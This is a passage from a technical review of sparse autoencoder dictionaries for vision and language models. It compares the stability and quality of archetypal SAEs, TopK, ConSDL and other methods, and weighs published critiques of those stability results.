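In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of the atoms in a dictionary had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. This pattern is closer to a split between reliable and unreliable atoms than to uniform instability. Nobody has published the same breakdown for DINOv2.

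### Atoms as mixtures of activations

Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced archetypal analysis in 1994. It describes each data point as a mixture of a few archetypes, and each archetype as a mixture of data points. Fel and colleagues keep the second half. If A holds one activation vector per row, the dictionary is

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

Each atom is thus a weighted average of real tokens and lies in the convex hull of the data, the set of all such averages. The method leaves the encoder and the sparsity rule unchanged, so it works with TopK, JumpReLU or any other rule.

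Fel and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE can learn atoms whose directions have little to do with any activation, and that these atoms depend heavily on the seed. They also worry that probing the encoder along such directions may not engage any of its real mechanisms.

The formula is impractical as it stands. With 250 million DINOv2 tokens and 3,840 atoms, five times the encoder's 768 dimensions, W would have 960 billion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a much smaller matrix C, which they compute in advance and never change:

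$$D = WC$$

Ideally, C would hold the hull's corners, or extreme points, because every other point in the hull is a weighted average of them. Finding the corners in 768 dimensions is not feasible. There might also be almost as many corners as data points, since most points are likely to be corners in so many dimensions.

Fel and colleagues instead use k-means, which sorts the tokens into groups and represents each group by its average, or centroid. With 32,000 centroids, each represents about 7,800 tokens, and W shrinks to 123 million entries. They also tried three methods that select unusual points, and a hull computed on ten principal components, but k-means gave the best results. Unusual tokens are probably poorly suited to describing common ones.

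A small example shows how the mixing works. Take three centroids in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and give them weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25:

$$0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.25\,(0, 1) + 0.25\,(1, 1) = (0.75,\ 0.5)$$

Like every permitted atom, this one lies inside the triangle formed by the three centroids. The latent's code scales the atom, so a code of 2 contributes (1.5, 1) to the reconstruction. But no choice of weights gives an atom with a negative coordinate.

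Centroids are averages, so they lie inside the hull of the data, and their own hull is smaller. Stretching an atom makes up for lost length but not for lost directions. Fel and colleagues therefore add a relaxed version, which lets each atom leave the hull by a small amount:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert \le \delta$$

In the example, the atom (−0.1, 1) is possible if δ is at least 0.1, with all the weight on (0, 1) and Λᵢ set to (−0.1, 0). The paper's formula limits the squared size of Λ as a whole, whereas its code limits the length of each row, as in this example. The code sets δ to 1 by default. If every coordinate has a variance of one, a typical DINOv2 token has a length of about √768 ≈ 28, so the default can turn an atom of that length by only about two degrees, though it can turn a short atom much further.

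### Centring weakens the constraint

Which atoms the constraint rules out depends on whether the activations have a mean of zero. Suppose the three clusters in the example are equally large, so the overall mean is (2/3, 2/3). Subtracting it moves the centroids to (1/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3), and the triangle they form now contains the origin. Mixing the first two equally gives (−1/6, −1/6), which points in a direction no atom could take before. Atoms can now point in any direction, as long as they are short.

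The same holds for real activations. The average of the centroids, weighted by cluster size, is the overall mean, which is zero after centring. All the weights are positive, so if the centroids span the whole space, zero lies strictly inside their hull. A short enough vector in any direction is then a permitted atom.

The stability score compares only the directions of atoms. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised every coordinate, which includes subtracting its mean. In that case, one could scale any two dictionaries to fit inside the hull, however much they disagreed, so the constraint doesn't force two runs to agree. It could still affect training by limiting the length of atoms, since short atoms need larger latents and TopK ranks latents by size. It also changes how gradients move the atoms.

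Fel and colleagues do prove a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be, but the bound is too loose to help. For two runs on the same data, it is

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \le 2\sqrt{k}\,\lVert A \rVert_F$$

The right-hand side of the bound grows with the number of tokens. For 250 million tokens of unit length, ‖A‖_F is about 15,800. But an average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so two atoms are at most 2 apart and the total distance is at most 2√k. The proved bound is nearly 16,000 times larger than this simple limit. It holds for any two choices of W, so it is not evidence that training leads to similar ones.

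### Results on DINOv2

The main comparison uses dictionaries of 2,000 atoms for DINOv2, trained on ImageNet. The codes are 90% zeros, so about 200 latents are active per token, far more than in most of the TopK dictionaries described so far. The archetypal SAE is the relaxed version combined with TopK. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between each atom and its closest real token.

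| Dictionary | Explained variance | Stability | Similarity to nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.45 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.45 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.57 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.91 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.94 |

The archetypal dictionary is about as stable as the two older factorisation methods and reconstructs almost as well as TopK. About 2% of its latents are dead, while TopK has none. The L1 dictionary, which uses no archetypes, is also noticeably more stable than TopK but explains 5.6 points less variance.

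It is less clear that atoms should resemble whole tokens. If a token is the sum of four orthogonal atoms of equal strength, its cosine similarity to each is only 0.5. A dictionary with exactly the right atoms could therefore score far below 0.94. A high score means that the atoms resemble data, but some of them may be mixtures that a good sparse code would separate.

Fel and colleagues define "connectivity" as one minus the share of pairs of latents that ever fire together, so a higher score means that fewer pairs combine. However, they interpret a high score as a sign that many concepts can combine. The archetypal dictionary scores 0.159 and TopK scores 0.002.

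### Classifier directions and collages

Separate runs could produce the same atoms without those atoms being useful, so Fel and colleagues added two tests of quality. The first, which they call plausibility, uses encoders with a trained classifier on top. The classifier has one weight vector per class, and these vectors are directions that demonstrably affect its output. The score is the similarity between each class's weight vector and the atom closest to it, averaged over all classes. An exact match for every class would give 1.

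| Encoder | Atoms | TopK | Archetypal, δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50 | 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer | 512 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Vision transformer | 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

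The archetypal dictionaries score much higher in most rows, though on ConvNeXt two of the relaxed settings score below TopK when the dictionary is small. TopK's scores are strikingly low. If the vision transformer has 768 dimensions, 512 random directions would score about 0.11, close to TopK's 0.13.

With 32,000 atoms, the loosest setting of δ does best on all three encoders. This is harder to explain, because the strictest setting should do best if the benefit came from keeping atoms inside the hull.

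Part of the advantage may come from k-means. A classifier's weight vector for a class often points roughly towards that class's average activation, and a centroid is an average of similar activations, so a dictionary that starts from centroids could score well before any training. Scoring both the raw centroids and a plain TopK dictionary that starts from them would show how much the constraint adds.

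For the second test, Fel and colleagues generated pictures of objects such as gems, flowers and cocktails, and pasted four of them into each collage. Each of the 12 sets has 9 to 20 different objects, 2,000 training collages and 2,000 test collages. The SAE receives one pooled vector per collage and has as many latents as the set has objects. For each object, the researchers pick the latent and threshold that best predict whether the object is present. On DINOv2, the accuracy averaged over the sets is 0.95 for the archetypal SAE, 0.81 for TopK and 0.77 for k-means. The other three encoders give similar results.

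The gap is larger than it looks because each collage contains only four of the 20 objects, so a latent that never fires scores 80% accuracy. TopK may have learned little that this test can detect, whereas the archetypal SAE clearly separated most of the objects.

The archetypal SAE may still benefit from its initialisation, even though k-means does poorly here. K-means assigns each collage to a single cluster, so it can't identify four objects at once, but its centroids could still be good starting atoms. The test is also small. A dictionary of 20 latents has no spares, so a few badly placed initial atoms could make a randomly initialised TopK SAE miss several objects.

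### An identical start

The archetypal code initializes W to the identity matrix, so each atom starts as the centroid with the same index. Two runs that share the same C therefore begin training with identical dictionaries, though their encoder weights and batch order can still differ. The TopK runs in the comparison start from different random dictionaries, so their atoms can match only if they converge during training.

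Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move towards each other as they train. Only stabilisation shows that the data favour certain atoms, because two runs that start with the same dictionary and hardly change it will end up almost identical whatever the data.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the initialization, they used Fel and colleagues' published example notebook and initialized the atoms of a plain TopK SAE with the same centroids. They ran the comparison on DINOv2 patches and on layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Their distance metric is one minus the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, so lower is better.

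| Dictionary | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: distance | Pythia: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

On DINOv2, the plain SAE with the centroid start reaches an average similarity of 0.932, almost exactly what Fel and colleagues reported for their archetypal dictionary, so the archetypal constraint isn't needed for high agreement. In this test, turning the constraint on lowers the similarity to 0.757.

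The two ablations that Brzozowski and Chung present are the same experiment. In the first, they switch off the archetypal SAE's constraint, which freezes W and makes Λ an ordinary dictionary initialized at the centroids. In the second, they initialize an ordinary dictionary at the centroids. As they note, the results match to the last digit because the computations are the same.

The archetypal runs may drift apart more because of how they train. The optimiser Adam changes each trainable number by roughly the learning rate at each step. In a plain SAE, those numbers are an atom's own 768 coordinates. In an archetypal SAE, they are the atom's weights on thousands of centroids, each a long vector, so the same learning rate can move the atom much further. A lower learning rate for these weights, W, might narrow the gap, but Brzozowski and Chung tried only the notebook's settings.

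The vision test is also very small and uses only pictures of rabbits. Its dictionaries explain less than 60% of the variance, compared with nearly 90% in the original paper. If the rabbits come from one ImageNet class of about 1,300 pictures, 20 epochs cover at most seven million patches, whereas Fel and colleagues trained on up to 12.5 billion. Atoms have less time to move away from their starting points in a short run, which favours any method with a shared start. At full scale, the plain SAE's agreement might fall below 0.93. Brzozowski and Chung also report only one distance for each condition, with no measure of spread over repeated pairs of runs.

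These limits don't make the original claim sound, because the published comparison used a shared initialization for only one of the two methods, which is a flaw at any scale. It is still uncertain how much of the gain from 0.54 to 0.93 came from that initialization.

### When the mean inflates similarity

The second criticism concerns cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors from the origin. If all activations share a large mean, their centroids lie in a narrow cone around it, and any two of them look similar. Brzozowski and Chung found that the average similarity between two different DINOv2 centroids fell from 0.298 to −0.001 when they subtracted the mean. For Pythia, it fell from 0.362 to 0.002.

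Standardising the activations, as the original paper describes, would prevent the problem. But Brzozowski and Chung found no centring or standardisation in the public notebook or in Overcomplete, the library behind it, and they conclude that the reported scores were computed without this correction. They have shown this for the notebook but not for the paper's large experiments, because Overcomplete leaves standardisation to the user and Fel and colleagues could have done it in a separate script.

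The published figures suggest that the effect on the main result was small in any case. Fel and colleagues report a "stable rank" of 5.89 for the archetypal dictionary, compared with 141.6 for TopK. For atoms of unit length, the average similarity between two atoms can't exceed one divided by the stable rank, which is 0.17 here. Suppose a shared component accounts for all of that 0.17. A matched pair with a similarity of 0.927 would then have a similarity s in everything else, where

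$$0.927 = 0.17 + 0.83\,s, \qquad s \approx 0.91$$

Removing the shared component would lower the score by less than two points. An offset matters much more for unrelated atoms, whose score it can raise from zero to 0.3. Brzozowski and Chung say that their main conclusion doesn't depend on this criticism.

Fel and colleagues interpret the low stable rank as a sign of a well-structured dictionary. It means that a single direction accounts for about 17% of the atoms' squared length. That direction could be a meaningful axis, but it could also be an uncorrected mean.

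The archetypal argument also has a problem whether or not the activations are centred. If they are centred, the hull restricts the length of atoms but not their direction, so it gives no geometric reason to expect agreement. If they are not, the hull does restrict direction, but some of the agreement is an artefact of the shared mean.

### Starting from different places

A direct test of convergence needs archetypal runs with different starting dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung ran one on Pythia-160m, with 4,096 latents, 4,096 centroids, k = 20 and 50 million tokens of text. They drew W and Λ at random for each run and measured the nearest-neighbour distance between runs throughout training. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this test. The archetypal runs started about 0.88 apart and ended at about 0.35, while plain TopK runs, which also started far apart, ended at about 0.17.

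The random initialisation may have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. Brzozowski and Chung don't describe how they distributed the initial weights W. If they spread them over all 4,096 centroids, every atom began as an average of nearly all the centroids. After centring, such an average would be very short, perhaps a hundredth of the length of a typical centroid. The random offset Λ would then largely determine the atom's direction, and training would first have to learn W almost from scratch.

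Two of their results are also hard to reconcile. In the same experiment, two archetypal runs with a shared start stayed about zero apart for all 24,400 steps, but in the notebook test on the same layer of the same model, such runs ended 0.170 apart. The two tests use different text and slightly different measures, but a flat line at zero suggests that the atoms hardly moved. If something limited how much W changed in the longer run, it could also explain the slow convergence from random starts. Plotting each atom's distance from its starting point would settle this.

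Separate runs of k-means would be a more natural source of different starting points. K-means begins from random guesses and lists its clusters in no particular order. With 2,000 atoms and 32,000 centroids, the identity matrix uses only the first 2,000 centroids, or one in 16, so a second team that ran k-means with its own seed would start with a largely different set of atoms. Neither paper tests this case, which is the one that would show whether others would find the same concepts.

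Even plain TopK runs don't converge completely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, the share of atoms that rarely reappeared across runs fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% and remained there even after 10 billion tokens. These atoms pointed in different directions in each run but together covered roughly the same region of activation space.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They confined 20 of the features to a plane, where many sets of atoms can describe the data about equally well. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run. Atoms for the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly.

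Starting every run with the same atoms in that plane would hide this ambiguity. The runs may well end with matching atoms, even if these aren't the true features. Disagreement between random starts is useful because it identifies the atoms that the data don't determine.

### What is left of the case for archetypes

The critique leaves no evidence that the archetypal constraint makes separate runs converge on similar dictionaries. Fel and colleagues never tested whether it does, and the only test so far, on a language model, suggests it does not. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose making dictionaries consistent by tying each latent's encoder weights to its atom instead, but they also tested this only on language models.

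Brzozowski and Chung make claims only about stability. Their critique doesn't address the results on classifier directions and collages, and they did not measure how closely the atoms resemble real tokens. All three results could still be due to the constraint, but they share a weakness with the stability result, because the archetypal SAE starts from k-means centroids and the plain SAE does not. The collage test would be the easiest to repeat, since it needs only 2,000 training vectors and at most 20 latents per set.

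As of December 2026, Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and no larger replication seems to exist. Gerasimov and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison because they could not get competitive reconstruction on text, which is consistent with the 18-point loss on Pythia. The loss seems much smaller in vision, at 0.2 points in the original paper and three points in the rabbit test. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the loss to the smaller range of permitted atoms. But they centred the activations, so short atoms or slow training are more likely causes than forbidden directions.

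The dispute also affects *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which used the archetypal constraint for its DINOv2 dictionary because the constraint was reported to make dictionaries stable. That dictionary has 32,000 atoms built from 128,000 centroids, uses BatchTopK with k = 8 and explains more than 88% of the variance. The critique doesn't make its atoms any less real, and anyone can examine them in the released version. But the constraint is no longer a reason to expect that a second dictionary, trained from other centroids, would contain the same hundreds of register-only latents.

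Researchers who only want their own runs to agree, for example to compare two sets of training images atom by atom, can more simply start a plain TopK SAE from a fixed set of centroids. The archetypal version needs a much larger matrix, W, during training. With 32,000 atoms and 128,000 centroids, W has 4.1 billion entries and takes 16 GB at 32 bits per number, not counting the optimiser's copies. An ordinary decoder of the same width takes 98 MB.

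## Seven methods compared on the same CLIP and DINOv2 activations

The archetypal SAE and the TopK SAE it was meant to improve on were initialized differently, which made their stability scores hard to compare. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of dictionary on the same activations, each from three random seeds. For vision, they used activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and DINOv2's ViT-B/14, with the class token and all patches, and made one pass over ImageNet. The dictionaries have 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents (4, 8 or 16 times the 768 dimensions), with about 32, 64 or 128 active per token.

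The comparison uses two measures of agreement between seeds. Dictionary consistency is the average cosine similarity of atoms after Hungarian matching, which Fel and colleagues call stability. Coefficient consistency is the correlation between the activations of the same matched atoms over a sample of tokens. This is stricter because two atoms can point in the same direction and still activate on different patches.

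The seven methods are ReLU with L1, TopK, BatchTopK, the nested Matryoshka dictionary, MP-SAE, iSAE and Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning).

### Matching pursuit and iSAE

MP-SAE replaces the encoder's single pass with matching pursuit, a greedy method from the 1990s. The residual r starts as the centred token. At each step, MP-SAE finds the atom with the largest w·r, adds w·r to that atom's latent and subtracts the atom's contribution from r. A latent's value therefore depends on the atoms chosen before it, whereas an ordinary encoder computes each latent separately.

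iSAE keeps TopK's single pass but selects latents by absolute size and lets them be negative. One atom can then serve for a direction and its opposite, such as the white and black shirts in DINOv2, which would otherwise need two atoms. iSAE also adds a penalty that discourages dictionaries in which two different sparse codes give nearly the same reconstruction.

### ConSDL step by step

ConSDL has no encoder. For each token x, it solves for the code that best fits the current dictionary W, with bias b:

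$$a = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert x - b - Wa\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j a_j$$

The solver is FISTA, a standard algorithm for this kind of problem. The code starts at zero. Each iteration moves it a short way down the gradient of the reconstruction error, subtracts a small constant from every latent to apply the penalty, and sets negative values to zero. A momentum term speeds this up by carrying over part of the previous move. The vision dictionaries use 30 or 50 iterations per token.

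The penalty shrinks the latents, as in any L1 dictionary. ConSDL therefore corrects their sizes in a second run of 5 to 60 steps, which drops the penalty and changes only the latents that are already active.

A two-dimensional example shows how these ways of computing a code differ. If the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a token made of twice the first plus once the second is (2.6, 0.8).

| Method | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Squared error |
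|---|---|---|---|
| True code | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One pass, encoder equal to the atoms | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.66 |
| Matching pursuit, two picks | 2.6 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Solved with λ = 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Solved, then refitted | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The single pass counts the overlap between the atoms twice. Matching pursuit gives all of the overlap to whichever atom it picks first. The penalised solution splits the overlap correctly but subtracts 0.5 from each latent, and refitting restores the lost amount.

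With the codes fixed, ConSDL takes one gradient step on the atoms and the bias, then rescales every atom to unit length. The loss for this step is the reconstruction error plus a similarity penalty. For each active atom, ConSDL finds the most similar atom that is active on the same token and penalises the pair if their cosine similarity exceeds a margin. Similar atoms that are never active on the same token are not penalised. ConSDL then runs the solver on the next batch.

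### What a single pass misses

In the two-atom example, a trained linear encoder could avoid the error by learning the inverse of the dictionary. A dictionary of 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions has no inverse, so every latent picks up interference from the others.

Choi and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial data with known atoms. They drew random atoms in 768 dimensions and made each vector from about 60 of them, with strengths near 1. At that density, overlap with the active atoms typically gives an absent atom a reading of about 0.3, positive or negative. If the encoder's directions match the atoms and a latent fires when its reading exceeds 0.5, about one in 20 absent latents fires by mistake. That is around 150 false activations with 3,072 atoms and 600 with 12,288, compared with about 60 true ones. Training can improve on this encoder, but the problem still grows with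 the size of the dictionary.

The table gives the average similarity between learned and true atoms when all atoms are equally common.

| Method | 3,072 atoms | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| MP-SAE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
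| iSAE | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

At the largest size, TopK's score of 0.18 is close to no recovery, since TopK dictionaries from different seeds score 0.15 against each other. MP-SAE collapses between 6,144 and 9,216 atoms, so computing the code in several steps is not enough by itself to prevent collapse.

Choi and colleagues tested whether the errors came from the codes or the atoms by freezing the trained TopK dictionaries and solving for the codes with FISTA. With 3,072 atoms, the correlation between the learned and true latents rose from 0.86 to 0.95, and explained variance rose from 81% to 92% with the same 60 active latents. With 12,288 atoms, the correlation stayed at 0.02. Better codes can't correct a dictionary that has learned the wrong atoms, so ConSDL solves for the codes throughout training.

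When an atom's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, making some atoms much rarer than others, ReLU's recovery with 3,072 atoms fell from 0.98 to 0.33. ConSDL's recovery never fell below 0.92. TopK's recovery with 12,288 atoms rose from 0.18 to 0.36, presumably because the common atoms became easier to learn.

The artificial data suit ConSDL unusually well because they match the model its solver assumes. Every vector is an exact sum of a few atoms with positive weights, with no noise and no tendency for particular atoms to occur together. The ranking also differs on images. ReLU comes second on the artificial data at the two largest sizes, but it often does worse than TopK on real CLIP and DINOv2 activations.

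### Consistency on real activations

Each cell in the next table gives dictionary consistency followed by coefficient consistency, with about 32 latents active.

| Method | CLIP, 4× | CLIP, 8× | CLIP, 16× | DINOv2, 4× | DINOv2, 8× | DINOv2, 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.57 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.28 |
| TopK | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.37 |
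| BatchTopK | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.29 |
| Matryoshka | 0.51 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.50 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.22 |
| MP-SAE | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.75 / 0.44 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.31 |
| iSAE | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.75 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.29 |
| ConSDL | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.66 |

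At the smallest width on DINOv2, TopK does as well as ConSDL, but its scores fall quickly as the dictionary widens, and at 16× it is well behind ConSDL. Matryoshka has the lowest dictionary consistency in every column. MP-SAE and iSAE have the two highest dictionary consistency scores at 16× on CLIP, but they score only 0.27 for their coefficients.

Coefficient consistency is probably the better guide to whether two runs found the same features. In the artificial data, its correlation with true recovery was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for dictionary consistency. Comparing atoms alone can be misleading. In one artificial setting with 9,216 atoms, MP-SAE's runs agreed with each other at 0.61 but matched the true atoms at only 0.20. Their coefficient consistency was 0.04, which correctly indicated poor recovery.

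iSAE's coefficient scores need more care. Its latents have signs, so an atom in one run may match its exact opposite in another, with every activation reversed, and a plain correlation would count that as disagreement. For CLIP at 16× with 128 active latents, Choi and colleagues report 0.37 in their main results and 0.59 in a separate check. For ConSDL in the same setting they report 0.66 in one place and 0.74 in another. Either way ConSDL leads, but its margin over iSAE is uncertain.

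The paper reports headline gains of 17.6% in dictionary consistency and 35.9% in coefficient consistency, averaged over CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models. Both gains are relative to the average of the six other methods, some of which are weak. Relative to the best other method on each measure, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%.

ConSDL also had an advantage in tuning. TopK's sparsity is set directly by k, whereas ConSDL reaches a target sparsity by adjusting λ. Among the runs near the target, Choi and colleagues kept the one with the highest product of dictionary consistency and usable atoms. They chose the ReLU runs the same way, but ConSDL has more settings to vary, and selecting on the score being compared favours the method with more runs to choose from. In the one setting where they show the alternative runs, several ConSDL runs beat the best other method, so selection can't explain its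 whole lead there.

### Duplicated atoms, dead latents and reconstruction

A dictionary can score well on consistency by learning the same atom several times. If each run contains three copies of an atom for grass, the matching finds three good pairs for a single concept. Choi and colleagues therefore count duplicated atoms. They group atoms so that every pair in a group has a cosine similarity above 0.6, then count the atoms in groups of two or more. They repeat this with thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and average the four counts.

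The next table covers the widest dictionaries, again with about 32 active latents. A latent counts as dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million tokens from the ImageNet validation images.

| Method | CLIP: R² | Duplicated | Dead | DINOv2: R² | Duplicated | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.89 | 109 | 0 | 0.94 | 187 | 96 |
| TopK | 0.94 | 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 218 | 1,300 |
| BatchTopK | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 2 | 0 |
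| Matryoshka | 0.93 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 | 64 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0.94 | 2,623 | 0 | 0.96 | 4,640 | 0 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 1,589 | 2,517 | 0.96 | 52 | 94 |
| ConSDL | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 704 |

More than a third of MP-SAE's atoms on DINOv2 are duplicates, which casts doubt on its lead in dictionary consistency. TopK averaged 1,300 dead latents despite the auxiliary loss, though its three runs differed greatly (standard deviation 1,126). BatchTopK had no dead latents on the same tokens.

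ConSDL loses some reconstruction accuracy, and the loss is larger at higher L0. On CLIP with 128 active latents, its widest dictionary leaves 8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 4% for TopK's. On DINOv2, ConSDL explains 95% of the variance with either 36 or 138 active latents. The refitting may be too short in these runs. At this width, the sparsest DINOv2 setting uses 40 refitting steps and the densest uses five, so the latents in the densest may still be too small.

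The ablation shows what each part of ConSDL contributes, using the widest CLIP dictionary at an L0 between 110 and 130.

| Version | Dictionary consistency | Coefficient consistency | Duplicated atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved codes only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 |

The bare solver scores higher than the full method on both measures, but three quarters of its 12,288 atoms are duplicates. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates from the version with refitting, at a threshold of 0.6, dictionary consistency fell from 0.85 to 0.78, the same as the full method. The similarity penalty therefore seems to put the duplicate atoms to use without much changing the agreement on distinct atoms. Refitting raises explained variance from 87% to 92% on CLIP. It matters more on the language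 model Pythia-160M, where 9,767 latents died without it and none died with it.

### Why TopK scored 0.54 before and 0.90 here

The TopK dictionaries that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2 scored only 0.54 on the same measure. The gap is most likely due to sparsity. Their dictionaries had about 200 of 2,000 latents active on each token, or one in ten, while the dictionaries that score 0.90 had 32 of 3,072, about one in a hundred. When Choi and colleagues raised the number of active latents to 128 at the same width, TopK's score fell to 0.82 on DINOv2, and from 0.80 to 0.65 on CLIP. With so many latents available for each token, many different sets of atoms reconstruct it about equally well, so two runs can easily end up with different sets.

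Preprocessing probably contributes too. Fel and colleagues report standardising every coordinate, which gives extra weight to dimensions that barely vary, while Choi and colleagues describe no such step. Choi's TopK dictionary explains 96% of the variance with 32 active latents, whereas Fel's explains 89.5% with about 200, so Fel's activations must have been much harder to compress.

Width is unlikely to explain the gap, because the earlier dictionaries were narrower, and narrow TopK dictionaries agree better when 32 latents are active. Training length is also an unlikely cause. Fel and colleagues report runs of 50 epochs, compared with one pass here, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, longer training reduced the share of unstable atoms until it levelled off. To see how much each difference matters, one could train a TopK dictionary with 2,000 latents and a k of 200 on Choi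 and colleagues' activations, with and without standardisation.

Choi and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs and DL-FISTA, an earlier method without an encoder, but left both out because they could not get results stable enough to compare. The comparison therefore doesn't settle the dispute over archetypal SAEs.

### Probing, finer features and cost

Consistent atoms may not be useful, so Choi and colleagues tested how well a few latents identify a class. For each class, they used 50 training images to pick the one or five latents that best separated it from the other classes. The six datasets cover objects, scenes, food, textures and facial expressions. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, for the widest dictionaries with about 128 active latents.

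| Method | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

ConSDL ranks first in probing only with a single CLIP latent. With five latents on DINOv2 it beats only iSAE, so its higher consistency doesn't lead to better probing there. MP-SAE does well despite its duplicates and poor coefficient consistency.

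iSAE's very low scores with one latent may come from the test. It uses the absolute value of the activation, so a latent that is positive for one concept and negative for its opposite scores both the same. The five-latent test fits a classifier to the signed values, and most of iSAE's deficit disappears.

ConSDL's extra atoms in wide dictionaries often represent narrower features. On CLIP, one golden retriever atom in the 4× dictionary corresponds to six in the 16× dictionary, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. Their cosine similarities to the 4× atom are between 0.65 and 0.75. ReLU and TopK have an almost identical retriever atom at both widths. The finer atoms help someone studying parts of dogs, but the narrow dictionary may be better for someone who wants a single retriever atom.

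ConSDL is slower than TopK because it solves for every code. On an H100 graphics card, training the widest CLIP dictionary takes 8.8 microseconds per token with ConSDL and 0.84 with TopK. One pass over the 252 million ImageNet tokens therefore takes about 37 minutes instead of three and a half, not counting the time to run CLIP. The timing assumes 30 solver iterations and five refitting steps, and some of the reported dictionaries used more. After training, ConSDL takes 23 times as long as TopK to compute codes. A user also can't compute a single ConSDL latent by itself, because its value depends on all the others.

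Other remedies need less compute, but so far they have been tested only on language models. Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training keeps the one-pass encoder but requires the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and its atom to be exactly 1. Without biases, a token consisting of one atom at strength a then gives that atom's latent the value a. In their tests, this left almost no dead latents and improved consistency across seeds, without an auxiliary loss. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the atoms from several ordinary runs, removed near-copies and initialized a new dictionary with the atoms that recurred most often. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

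### Does a matched latent do the same job?

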